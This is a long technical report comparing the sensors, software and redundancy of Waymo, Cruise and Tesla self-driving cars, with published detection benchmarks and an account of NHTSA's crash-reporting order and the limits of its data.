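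The sixth generation began driving without a human in February 2026, carrying Waymo's employees and their guests in the Ojai, an electric van built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. In August, Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). About 300 Ojais were in commercial service, or roughly one in 13 of Waymo's cars, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). Nearly all of the 270 million driverless miles that Waymo counted through June 2026 must therefore have been on earlier hardware, so they are little help in judging whether 23 sensors are as safe as 40.

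The Hyundai Ioniq 5 will carry the same system. In August, SiliconANGLE already counted some in the fleet, but Hyundai's president said on October 1 that deliveries had started that quarter (Choi, 2026, iNews24, in Korean). The earlier cars were probably for testing.

### Backup systems

Nobody in the car can take over, so Waymo duplicated other critical systems as well as the sensors. It lists a second steering motor with its own controller and power supply, a second braking system, and independent power sources for the critical driving systems. Two inertial units, which measure the car's acceleration and rotation, check each other, and either can take over if the other has a fault.

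Waymo has described two backup arrangements for the car's computer. In one, a secondary computer runs in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes the other, in which two halves of the computer normally share the work and either can take over from the other. This arrangement might let a car keep driving after a fault, although Waymo does not say whether it would finish the trip or pull over.

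Waymo's cars also have separate collision-avoidance systems, which watch the road ahead and behind and can brake if the main system doesn't respond. These backups add more protection if they have their own sensors, because mud on a shared camera could disable both systems. Waymo calls them independent but has not explained which sensors they use.

### Maps and localisation

Before Waymo starts operating in a new area, it maps the lane markings, kerbs, crosswalks, signs and signals in detail. The car then works out its position by matching its sensor data to the map, a process called localisation. Satellite positioning alone is not accurate enough, because it can be wrong by several metres among tall buildings, and a lane is only about 3.5 m wide.

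If the map places the kerb 1.8 m from the centre of the lane and the lidar measures it 1.5 m from the centre of the car, the car must be 0.3 m too close to the kerb. A landmark ahead, such as the pole of a stop sign, gives the car's position along the road in the same way. Between these measurements, the inertial units track how far the car has moved and turned.

The map also gives the software information that the sensors may be unable to detect at that moment, such as the position of lane markings under snow. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the map a "prior", meaning an expectation that new evidence can correct. Having the map leaves more computing power for whatever has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. But a map can be out of date. The software should rely on the cameras when they detect cones in a lane the map shows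 as open, but on the map when snow hides a lane marking. Waymo updates its maps continuously to reduce such conflicts, but has not published how the software chooses between map and sensors.

### How Waymo's software uses the data

Waymo once relied on many specialised programs, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights. It now uses a few large neural networks. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company describes them as parts of a "foundation model", a large network that engineers can adapt to several tasks. It has three parts:

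1. The **sensor fusion encoder** combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects with their properties, along with "embeddings", which are strings of numbers that represent what the network has learned to notice.
2. The **driving VLM** is a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. It uses camera data and draws on general knowledge from Google's Gemini model. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this part can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.
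3. The **world decoder** takes the output of the other two, predicts what other road users will do, and proposes a path for the car.

Specialised chips start processing the raw data before it reaches the main networks. For example, they can combine successive camera images to reduce noise in the dark. SiliconANGLE reports that each car has two of these chips.

The embeddings can contain more than a programmer would think to list. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that older systems recorded a fixed set of facts about each car, such as its type, speed and whether its turn signal was on. A learned description of a pedestrian might also include the position of the head, arms and legs. Waymo did not explain the details, so the article's account is an inference from an earlier research paper.

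Waymo trains the three parts together. When the decoder outputs a poor path during training, the correction passes back through the whole model, so the encoder gradually learns which details of the sensor data matter for driving. As with other learned fusion, the code probably has no explicit rule for weighing a radar reading against a camera image.

The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo uses it as a "teacher" to train a smaller "student" model that does the driving. A separate validation layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it. Waymo calls this layer independent, but its 2025 account indicates the checks use objects and road features produced by the foundation model. If the encoder missed a pedestrian, a check based on its list of objects would not catch the error. The layer would be more useful against a bad decision,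 such as crossing the path of a cyclist the encoder has detected.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a single network running from camera to steering was "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Tesla and the British company Wayve favour such networks because they expect a simpler design to improve more as data and computing power grow. Understanding AI considers the dispute exaggerated and suggests that Waymo could drop its sensor fusion encoder if it turned out to add little. In Waymo's published design, lidar and radar data enter through that encoder, while the driving vision-language model uses cameras, so removing the encoder would leave only camera input.

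Waymo also has to train and test this software on events that its cars rarely encounter. In February 2026, it announced a simulator that generates matching camera and lidar data for scenes such as a tornado or an elephant on the road (Waymo, 2026). The simulator can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. In that case it has to estimate the lidar points, because the dashcam didn't measure distance. A realistic simulation can test how the car responds to an elephant, but it is weaker evidence of how well a real lidar would detect one.

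### EMMA, Waymo's camera-based research model

Waymo has experimented with driving from cameras alone. In *EMMA*, Waymo researchers Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) adapted Gemini to plan a car's path. The model receives images from cameras around the car, a simple instruction such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions written as text. It returns the car's future positions, also as text. It uses no lidar, radar or detailed map.

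The researchers could also have the model reason in steps before it planned a path. It described the scene, gave the coordinates of important objects, described what they were doing, and chose a general action such as braking. This improved its planning by 6.7% on Waymo's internal data.

In the main test on Waymo's public motion data, the researchers compared EMMA's planned path with the one the car had really taken:

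| Model | Error over five seconds |
|---|---|
| MotionLM | 0.70 m |
| Wayformer | 0.63 m |
| EMMA with step-by-step reasoning | 0.66 m |
| The same, with extra training on Waymo's internal data | 0.54 m |

EMMA beat MotionLM even though MotionLM received object positions and road layouts derived largely from lidar. It beat Wayformer over five seconds only after the extra training, which drew on 24 million driving scenarios. A camera-based model can therefore plan well in recorded traffic when it has enough data. But the recorded car stayed on its original path whatever EMMA proposed, so EMMA's mistakes never affected what happened next. Hwang and colleagues warn that such tests are sometimes unreliable. In nuScenes, another dataset on which EMMA did well, a program can solve many scenes just by extending the car's past path.

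EMMA also detected objects well, with 16.3% better precision for vehicles than a leading camera-based method that found the same share of them. However, the scoring tolerated some error in distance, the quantity lidar measures best. EMMA's lead also shrank for objects further away, perhaps because it used lower-resolution images.

The paper lists several obstacles to using EMMA in a car:

- **Memory.** The model processes at most four images in sequence, so it can't reason about events over longer periods.
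- **Other sensors.** Gemini-type models don't normally accept lidar or radar data. Much less of such data exists for training, and the networks that process it are less developed than those for images.
- **Checking.** EMMA can list the objects it has found and explain its decision, but nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the path it chooses.
- **Testing.** A realistic test needs simulated camera images that change as the car moves, which takes a lot of computing power.
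- **Speed.** A faster version made three predictions a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 m between them.

These limits could matter on the road. In one case, EMMA was planning to move left when it missed a distant oncoming vehicle in one image, then detected it in the next. The delay would have left the car less time to change its plan.

Waymo (2024) showed EMMA yielding to a dog, although nobody had trained it to detect dogs. The driving VLM in Waymo's current system builds on the same idea, but the company says such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own. Waymo therefore uses the VLM for unusual situations and leaves quick reactions to the sensor fusion encoder.

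### Cruise's Chevrolet Bolt

General Motors bought Cruise in 2016 and presented the fourth version of Cruise's self-driving car in January 2018. The car was based on the electric Chevrolet Bolt and had five lidars, 16 cameras and 21 radars. According to Electronics360, the sensors covered long and short distances all around the car. Visor lists the radars as long-range, short-range and "articulating", meaning able to turn.

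Cruise had more than three times as many radars as Waymo, but its radar coverage wasn't necessarily better, because one imaging radar with a wide field of view can replace several narrower ones. The figures are from 2018, and the cars that carried paying passengers from 2022 may have differed.

General Motors (2018) divided the work of the car's computers among several systems. The perception system used sensor data and maps to build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings and track it over time. Behavioural control made the driving decisions. The company also listed remote assistance among these systems, so it treated help from people outside the car as a normal part of the design.

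Cruise duplicated hardware as a fallback, much as Waymo did. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told Fortune (2018) that the car had redundant computers, communications, electrical systems and brakes. This duplication protects against a broken part but not against software that misjudges a scene, as in the tracking failure during Cruise's October 2023 crash.

The 2018 test cars also had human backup. General Motors' *2018 Self-Driving Safety Report* describes a trained driver behind the wheel and a second trained person in the front passenger seat. General Motors planned to remove both people, along with the steering wheel and pedals, and launch a ride service in 2019. Cruise did not charge for a driverless ride until 2022.

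### What the companies have and have not published

| | Waymo, fifth generation | Waymo, sixth generation | Cruise, 2018 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle** | Jaguar I-PACE | Ojai, Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Chevrolet Bolt |
| **Status in late 2026** | Most of the fleet in August | Driverless since February, open to the public since August | Discontinued; General Motors ended funding in December 2024 |
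| **Cameras** | 29 | 13 | 16 |
| **Lidars** | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| **Radars** | 6 | 6 | 21 |
| **Total** | 40 | 23 | 42 |
| **Maps** | Detailed, made in advance | Detailed, made in advance | Used in perception |
| **Duplicated systems include** | Computer, steering, brakes, power | Two-part computer | Computer, communications, electrical systems, brakes |
| **Rule for conflicting sensors** | Not public | Not public | Not public |

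Besides its sensor counts, Waymo has published its Open Dataset, which contains about six hours of driving with synchronised camera and lidar data. Outside researchers can use it to test their own software on what Waymo's sensors record, but not to test the software that drives Waymo's cars.

Waymo has not published how often each generation detects a pedestrian at a given distance, or how much worse it does in fog. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the system perceived far more with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. The claim is plausible, but he gave no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell which sensor made the difference or in what conditions.

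The public knows even less about how either company's software handles conflicting sensor readings. Waymo's clearest example, the reflected stop sign, does not cover the more dangerous case in which radar indicates a stopped object ahead but the cameras and lidar detect nothing. The car could brake hard, slow down while it gathers more data, or treat the radar reading as false. Waymo's published design suggests that a trained network determines the response, but does not show what that response would be. General Motors explained the purpose of Cruise's perception system but gave no rule for such a case.

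## Do lidar and radar make perception better than cameras alone?

In published tests on the same recorded traffic, software that uses lidar as well as cameras locates objects more accurately than software that uses cameras alone. It also loses less of its accuracy at night or when something covers a lens. These tests cannot settle Tesla's argument that a car can drive safely without lidar, because they measure how well software finds objects in a recording, not how a car responds to them.

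### How Tesla's cars estimate distance and free space

Tesla's engineers first trained a neural network to label each pixel of an image as drivable or not. Ashok Elluswamy, now Tesla's vice-president of AI, told a research workshop that this method was weak because the car needs an answer in three dimensions, and a few pixels near the horizon can greatly affect the result (Elluswamy (2022), in *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote*). Estimating a distance for every pixel did not solve the problem, because the estimates looked decent only close to the car. Further away, straight walls came out wavy, and the edge of a vehicle blended into the background.

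Tesla replaced these methods with an "occupancy network", which divides the space around the car into small blocks and estimates how likely each one is to contain something. It works as follows:

1. Software corrects the images for differences between lenses and between cars.
2. A neural network extracts features from the image of each of the eight cameras.
3. For each position in space, the network searches the features from all the cameras for evidence about that position.
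4. It lines up the results from several moments, allowing for the car's own movement, and combines them.
5. It outputs the probability that something occupies each block, and an estimate of how the contents are moving.

The free space is made up of the blocks that are probably empty. The estimate of movement matters because without it, a car following another on a freeway would brake for the occupied space ahead, even though that space will be empty by the time the following car gets there. In 2022 each run of the network took 10 milliseconds, less than the time between two camera images.

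Images from successive moments provide clues about distance that a single image lacks. Suppose the car drives m metres straight towards a stationary object, whose width in the image grows from w₁ to w₂ pixels. The distance at the first image was

Z = m × w₂/(w₂ − w₁)

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a parked car 1.8 m wide fills 72 pixels at 50 m and 80 pixels after the camera has moved 5 m closer. The formula gives 5 × 80/(80 − 72) = 50 m. If the software measures 79 pixels instead of 80, the answer becomes 56 m. Tesla's network does not apply this formula, but it learns from the same changes in the images and has the same limits. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) noted that cars mostly travel straight ahead, so their cameras record a scene from few angles.

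Occupancy also helps with objects that software cannot classify. In one of Tesla's tests, a pickup truck that looked like a fence stopped for several minutes at a traffic light, and the network for moving objects no longer classed it as a moving object. An occupancy network can mark the space as full whatever the object is, but it cannot always determine whether the car needs to avoid it. Elluswamy (2023), in *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote*, gave the examples of smoke, which fills space but can be driven through, and paper blowing across the road.

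Tesla needs another source of correct distances to train such networks, because its customers' cars have no lidar. It reconstructs scenes from recorded video, using later images as well as earlier ones and sometimes combining the trips of several cars past the same place. Larger networks, too slow to run in a car, then label the reconstruction. Sun glare, raindrops and dirt on the windscreen can distort the reconstruction, so Elluswamy compares learned features as well as raw colours, because glare alters the features less.

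### From separate programs to one network

In 2022 Tesla's software still had separate stages for describing the scene and planning a path through it. By 2023 Elluswamy was presenting planning as one more task for a neural network. By 2025 a single network took in the video, the route and the car's speed, and directly produced the steering and acceleration. Engineers call this end-to-end learning because they can train everything between the camera and the controls together.

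Elluswamy gave two main reasons for the change. First, engineers struggle to write down what good driving is. For example, a car may have to cross into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and no simple rule sets how much risk is worth taking to do so. Second, information gets lost between the stages. If the perception stage passes the planner a list of objects, the list may not show that one of them was uncertain.

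Thirty seconds of video from seven or eight five-megapixel cameras comes to about two billion tokens, the units of data the network takes in. The network has to reduce them to roughly two, the next steering and acceleration commands. With so much input, it could easily learn a coincidence instead of a cause, so Tesla searches its fleet's recordings for rare and varied events to train on. In a video Elluswamy showed, a car ahead spun towards a barrier, and the Tesla braked before the car hit the barrier and bounced back into its lane.

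The same network can still produce a map of occupied space, a list of objects or an explanation in words. Engineers use these outputs to look for faults, but the car needs only the driving commands. A pedestrian appearing on the car's display therefore doesn't prove that the pedestrian affected the steering. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page about European approval of its driver assistance, describes the core network as learning to imitate good human driving. Such a network needs to estimate distance only as accurately as driving requires, so testing its depth estimates alone could make it look worse or better than it is.

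### Why Tesla removed radar

Tesla removed radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022. Thubron reported in *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* that the company then began phasing out ultrasonic sensors, which use sound to measure short distances.

Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, defended the change at a conference in June 2021. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that he said the vision system had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was now "starting to contribute noise". Karpathy cited a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who argued that when radar and vision disagree, it is better to believe vision and focus on improving it. InsideEVs explains that the radar could give false readings from a manhole cover or an overpass, partly because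 it measured height poorly.

A noisy sensor does not have to make a combined estimate worse, because the software can weight each measurement by the inverse of its variance, which gives a noisy sensor little influence. The sensor does harm if the software gives it too much weight or matches its echo to the wrong object, and both are real risks with a radar that cannot distinguish a bridge from a stopped car. Karpathy's argument is therefore reasonable for the radar Tesla had, but weaker for newer imaging radars, which measure height.

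Tesla also kept using radar to train its camera system. The first large dataset for the new system contained one million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects, and engineers used radar data to check the labels. Because this was done after the videos were recorded, software had plenty of time to compare the sources, and people could correct the result. Tesla then ran new versions of the network in the background in customers' cars and compared their output with the older network, the radar and the driver's actions. It repeated this cycle seven times. The process must have produced a lot of data comparing vision with radar, but Karpathy's talk illustrated the improvement with selected videos.

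Some Tesla engineers objected to removing radar. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* summarises a Washington Post investigation in which former employees described warnings that rain or bright sunlight could obscure the cameras and cause crashes.

The public evidence on Tesla's switch to cameras alone is mixed. Claims Journal reported at the time that NHTSA had removed its check marks for several safety features from Model 3 and Model Y cars built on or after April 27, 2021, and that IIHS planned to withdraw its top award until it had tested the new system. In December, IIHS rated the camera-only system's front crash prevention "superior" and restored the award, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Model Y Regains Top IIHS Top Safety Pick + Status* (2021). In its 2021 Impact Report, Tesla claimed that automatic braking for pedestrians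 performed "over 45% better" without radar than with it, but did not explain how it had measured this or whether both versions ran equally recent software.

Owners filed 34 complaints about "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for no visible reason, in 22 months and then 107 in the next three, according to CarExpert. The monthly rate rose from about 1.5 to 36. Removing radar may have contributed, as some former employees believe, but Tesla was also changing the software and expanding its test programme from thousands of drivers to tens of thousands. Track tests could easily miss this problem because they check whether a car brakes when it should.

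There appears to be no published study that isolates the effect of removing radar. Such a study would have to compare the same cars on the same roads, with equally well-developed software for each set of sensors. Tesla's figure and the complaints are both based on comparisons between systems that also differed in other ways.

### The argument over camera-only driving

Tesla's simplest argument is that people drive with their eyes. Karpathy took this as proof that images contain enough information about depth and speed, and said Tesla's own results had shown that neural networks could extract it. Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo accepts part of this argument. In a talk described in Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), he called cameras a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human performance. But he argued that "weak sensing"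 makes safety level off too early for a car meant to be far safer than people.

Dolgov's prediction may be right, but he did not show a measured curve. People also crash because they are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A camera-only car could avoid those crashes without seeing any better than a person, so it could crash less often than people do. But people drive with human eyes and a human brain, so their ability to drive does not prove that Tesla's cameras and computer are enough.

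Cost was once the strongest practical objection to lidar. Musk called lidar "a fool's errand", and an expensive sensor would be hard to fit to millions of private cars. Dolgov replied on the podcast Cheeky Pint that a decent car radar now costs tens of dollars, that lidar prices are falling in the same way, and that Waymo's latest hardware costs about as much as an elaborate driver-assistance system. Electrek has heard that a complete Waymo will soon cost around $60,000, and estimates Tesla's cost advantage at about $20,000 a car.

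A robotaxi can spread that difference over many more miles than a private car. By Waymo's figures, its 3,000 cars drive four million miles a week, or about 70,000 miles a year each. Over five years, $20,000 comes to less than 6 cents a mile, compared with 33 cents for a private car that covers 12,000 miles a year. Cost is therefore a much better argument against lidar in the cars Tesla sells than in its robotaxis.

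Tesla also argues that its approach can work in more places and learn from more data. Karpathy said lidar was tied to detailed maps, which he considered too much work to build and update everywhere, whereas a general vision system could drive on unfamiliar roads. Tesla also collects recordings of unusual events from millions of customers' cars. But lidar and maps are separate choices, since a car can measure the distance to a wall without a map of it. Waymo replies that its maps update continuously, and that supervised driving is no substitute for driverless miles because human drivers may unconsciously compensate in difficult situations. More recordings can teach a network what a rare object looks like, but they cannot restore detail that a camera failed to capture in the dark.

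In August 2025 Musk went further and argued that extra sensors make a car less safe. He was replying to Uber's chief executive, who had argued for using several types of sensor (Stocktwits). Musk asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (Electrek, 2025). He called this problem "sensor contention" and claimed it was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Three months later Waymo began offering freeway rides to some of its customers (*Waymo is proving Elon Musk wrong*, 2025).

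Dolgov's technical reply is that Waymo's software combines features from all the sensors into one estimate, rather than making three separate estimates and picking one. A trained network can still give too much weight to the wrong sensor, and researchers are still working on the problem. *SARFusion* (2026) describes software that keeps a camera prediction, a lidar prediction and a combined one, so it can choose among them according to the scene. *RAF* (2026), which combines cameras, lidar and imaging radar, points out that earlier methods did not deal with bad weather that hides only part of a camera's view.

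Musk is right that conflicting readings are a difficulty, but removing lidar and radar does not remove the uncertainty. If a camera mistakes a pale truck for the sky, a lidar reading can reveal the error. Without lidar, there is no conflicting reading to warn of the mistake. Dolgov himself, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), concedes that additional sensors bring "higher complexity".

Waymo's case for direct measurement rests partly on recordings from its own cars. Dolgov showed recordings of a dust storm in Phoenix, where lidar detected a pedestrian while the camera image was almost blank, and of children chasing dogs across an unlit street. In another case, a Waymo slowed for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus, which surprised Dolgov because none of the sensors can see through a bus. Laser pulses had passed under the bus and returned a faint, noisy trace of moving feet, from which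 the software inferred a person.

These recordings show that lidar can supply information the cameras lack. They don't establish how often this prevents a crash, because Waymo chose them to make its point and a camera-only car might have slowed down in the dust. Karpathy also showed videos in which Tesla's network kept track of objects through dust, debris and clouds of snow.

Waymo and Tesla both have ways to cope with a dirty or broken camera. A branch once lodged on a Waymo where the wipers could not remove it, and the car used its other sensors to return to the depot. Tesla relies on its cameras' overlapping views. In *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection*, a recall notice about a fault in detecting a blocked door-pillar camera, Tesla argued that the remaining cameras and the use of video kept lane changes safe. Overlap helps when mud covers one lens, but much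 less in darkness or fog, which affect all the cameras at once. NHTSA has investigated Tesla's driver assistance over crashes in low visibility.

Waymo's broadest claim is that its more than 200 million driverless miles show that cameras are not enough. Those miles are evidence that a car with lidar, radar and cameras can drive itself at scale, but not that it needs all three, because Waymo did not drive a comparable distance without lidar. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants for the whole industry would favour Waymo, and that rapid progress in AI could still prove its rivals right.

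### Comparing sensors on the same data

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing software on the same recorded scenes with and without the lidar data. Many use nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. The recording car had six cameras, five radars and a lidar that scans 32 rows.

The usual score is mean average precision, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 100%. It rewards software for finding a large share of the objects with few false detections. A detection counts only if its centre lies close enough to the centre of the real object on the ground. The test uses limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m and averages the results over these limits and ten classes of object. A second measure, the nuScenes Detection Score or NDS, also takes account of how well the software describes what it finds:

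NDS = ½ × mAP + ½ × (1 − average error)

The average covers errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. Each error is capped at 1. Software with an mAP of 60% and an average error of 0.3 would score 65%.

Both measures depend heavily on distance. If software detects a car 45 m away but places it at 50 m, the detection fails at every limit and counts as both a missed car and a false one. A camera-only system may therefore score low because it misplaced objects that it did notice.

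*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) tests how covering a sensor affects BEVFusion, a method that merges camera and lidar data in a bird's-eye view. With clear sensors, the mean average precision for detecting objects was 35.6% with cameras alone, 64.7% with lidar alone and 68.5% with both. Moderately obstructing the cameras cut the camera-only score to 20.9%, but the combined score only to 65.7%. Obstructing the lidar lowered the combined score more, to 50.1%.

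The combined system coped well with dirty cameras mainly because it already depended on lidar. Adding cameras to a working lidar raised performance by less than four percentage points. The obstructions were artificial, so the results show how the software reacts to missing data, but not how often mud or ice would cause such a loss.

Liu and colleagues introduced BEVFusion and divided the nuScenes results by conditions, including real rain and darkness. They compared it with BEVDet, which uses only cameras, and CenterPoint, which uses only lidar. The table gives the mAP in per cent.

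| | Dry | Rain | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cameras only (BEVDet)** | 32.9 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 13.5 |
| **Lidar only (CenterPoint)** | 62.9 | 59.2 | 62.8 | 35.4 |
| **Cameras and lidar (BEVFusion)** | 68.2 | 69.9 | 68.5 | 42.8 |

At night the camera-only score fell by 60%, the lidar-only score by 44%, and the combined score by 38%. Darkness does not impair lidar, so the night scenes must have been harder for other reasons, such as the mix of objects in them, and only part of the cameras' loss is due to the dark. Rain did not lower the camera-only score, either because the recorded rain was too light to matter or because the rainy scenes happened to be easier.

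To test worse weather, Dong, Kang and colleagues added simulated snow, rain, fog and sunlight to the nuScenes recordings in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (2023). *SARFusion* tests its software in the same four conditions. These are three of Dong and colleagues' results, again as mAP in per cent. BEVFormer is a camera-only system that combines images over time.

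| | Original data | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cameras only (BEVFormer)** | 42 | 6 | 25 | 33 | 42 |
| **Lidar only (CenterPoint)** | 59 | 56 | 56 | 44 | 54 |
| **Cameras and lidar (BEVFusion)** | 68 | 63 | 66 | 54 | 64 |

The combined system scored highest in every condition, and simulated snow almost disabled the camera-only one. In fog, both lost about 21% of their original score, so lidar gave no extra protection. This is why *RAF* and similar work add radar. Distortions due to motion, including errors in correcting lidar points for the car's own movement, were among the most damaging in the study, which supports Tesla's point that more sensors create more ways for the system to fail.

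Because the simulation is imperfect, its ranking of the systems is more reliable than the size of any one drop in score. Simulated glare left BEVFormer's score unchanged, although low sun makes it hard for human drivers to see. The steep drop in snow may be partly due to an image filter unlike anything in the software's training data.

The gap has narrowed in good conditions. In 2023 Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced StreamPETR, a camera-only system that carries information about each object from one image to the next. With a large image network, it scored 62.0% mAP and 67.6% NDS on the nuScenes test scenes. CenterPoint, a leading lidar-only system two years earlier, had scored 60.3% and 67.3%. BEVFusion scored higher than both, with 70.2% and 72.9%. Its lead over StreamPETR was about 8 points of mAP, compared with 33 in the obstruction study. Much of that larger gap therefore came from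 a weak camera network, not from the cameras themselves.

The nuScenes dataset favours lidar in one respect and cameras in another. Annotators used lidar data to draw the correct boxes, and the test leaves out objects that no lidar or radar point touched, so cameras get no credit for detecting a dark object that only they recorded. But the test also ignores cars beyond 50 m and pedestrians beyond 40 m, which helps cameras because their distance errors grow quickly at those ranges. At 105 km/h a car covers 50 m in 1.7 seconds, so freeway driving requires detecting objects farther away than the test covers.

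None of these comparisons measures what radar alone adds to cameras, so they don't show whether Tesla was right to drop radar in 2021. They are also a poor guide to the accuracy of Tesla's current network, which was trained on far more video than nuScenes contains.

### Why a better score may not prevent crashes

A detection score gives most objects equal weight. A parked car behind a fence counts as much as a car pulling out in front, although only the second can cause a crash. Software that gets better at detecting parked cars but slightly worse at detecting cyclists crossing the road could therefore score higher and be more dangerous.

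The timing of mistakes matters too. Suppose two systems each observe 100 pedestrians in 50 successive images. The first misses each pedestrian in 10% of the images, but the misses are scattered and tracking fills the gaps. The second detects 98 pedestrians in every image but never detects the other two. The second system is more likely to hit somebody, even though it would get the better score, with a miss rate of 2% rather than 10%.

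How a car responds to what it detects can matter as much as how well it detects it. A car that slows down when its camera detections are uncertain may be safer than one that detects more but drives faster. Lidar can also have benefits besides preventing crashes, such as letting a car drive at normal speed in the dark where a camera-only car would have to drive very slowly.

Waymo and Tesla agree that tests on recordings are not enough, because recorded traffic does not react to the software. Elluswamy warned that a network's results on recorded data "might look amazing" but not lead to good driving. Both companies therefore use simulations in which the software's decisions change what happens next. Tesla's simulator generates images for all eight cameras and can replay an old failure, such as passing too close to a pedestrian, to check whether a newer network avoids it.

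Engineers could also use such a simulator to test the sensors. They would train one system with lidar and radar and another without, give both the same effort and data, and count the collisions over many simulated miles. Waymo is closest to being able to do this because its simulator generates both lidar and camera data. It reports that using all three types of sensor improved its software's perception, but that result does not measure how often the car would have crashed.

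## Where does the public crash data come from, and what does it leave out?

Most public data on crashes involving driving automation in the United States comes from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021 to learn quickly about possible defects. It is the only national source of crash data on self-driving vehicles, according to IIHS, so researchers also use it to study crash rates, although NHTSA did not design it for that. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and rules out "apples-to-apples" comparisons of different technologies.

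### What companies must report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies only to the manufacturers, developers and operators it names, of which there were 106 in 2026, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). Car owners and dealers do not have to report anything.

The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything. For example, if a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide as they swerve, its operator may have to file a report.

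A crash is reportable only if the automation was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it, so a crash is not exempt if the driver took control ten seconds before impact. Even a failed attempt to switch the system on during that time counts. NHTSA says the window allows for the handover between car and driver, and for confusion about which of them is driving. But a car at 105 km/h covers 875 m in 30 seconds, so the automation may have had little to do with some reported crashes.

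The deadline runs from the day the company receives "notice", which can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it has not verified the claim. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

| | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| **Engagement window** | From 30 seconds before the crash until it ends | The same |
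| **Report due five calendar days after notice** | Death, transport to hospital for treatment, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except that a tow-away alone is not enough |
| **Report due by the 15th of the next month** | Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000; below that, only if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object | None |
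| **Updates to five-day reports** | By the 15th of the month after the company receives important new information | The same |
| **Reports NHTSA expects per year** | 5,425 | 3,704 |

If a robotaxi scrapes a barrier and needs $3,000 of repairs, its operator must report the crash even if nobody is hurt, no airbag deploys and the car drives away. The manufacturer of a Level 2 car does not have to report the same crash. NHTSA justifies the stricter rule for robotaxis by pointing out that an automated driving system does all the driving.

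The expected totals in the table therefore don't show which kind of system is safer. Of the 5,425 expected automated-driving reports, 2,615 would be monthly reports of minor crashes, a category that does not exist for Level 2. The forecast also looks high, since *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) counted only 3,773 automated-driving filings in about five years, including updates.

### What changed in 2025

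Before June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update within ten days. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because it forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency's own follow-up often took several days to begin. It also stopped requiring companies to file in months when they had nothing to report.

The changes in what counts as reportable matter more for statistics. Operators of automated driving systems previously had to report every crash, even minor ones. For Level 2 systems, a tow-away alone used to require a report. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, still listed tow-aways as a Level 2 trigger in a March 2026 report, but the amended order itself limits that trigger to automated driving.

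Between May and July 2025, the reporting rule changed to exclude only minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the robotaxi. For example, if a driver backs into a stopped robotaxi and causes $600 of damage, the crash was reportable in May but not in July. A crash in which the robotaxi backs into the other car and causes the same damage is still reportable. The number of reports could therefore fall without any improvement in the driving, and the share of reported crashes in which the robotaxi struck something could rise.

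NHTSA reviewed the order again in 2026 and decided in May to keep it unchanged. It declined to require reports of near misses, which would have shown some failures that would have led to crashes without luck or another driver's reaction. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

### The missing miles

Companies do not have to report how far their vehicles drive or how many they operate. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the published counts are not adjusted for either. A company with 100 crashes in 100 million miles would have five times as many crashes as one with 20 in 5 million miles, but only a quarter of the crash rate.

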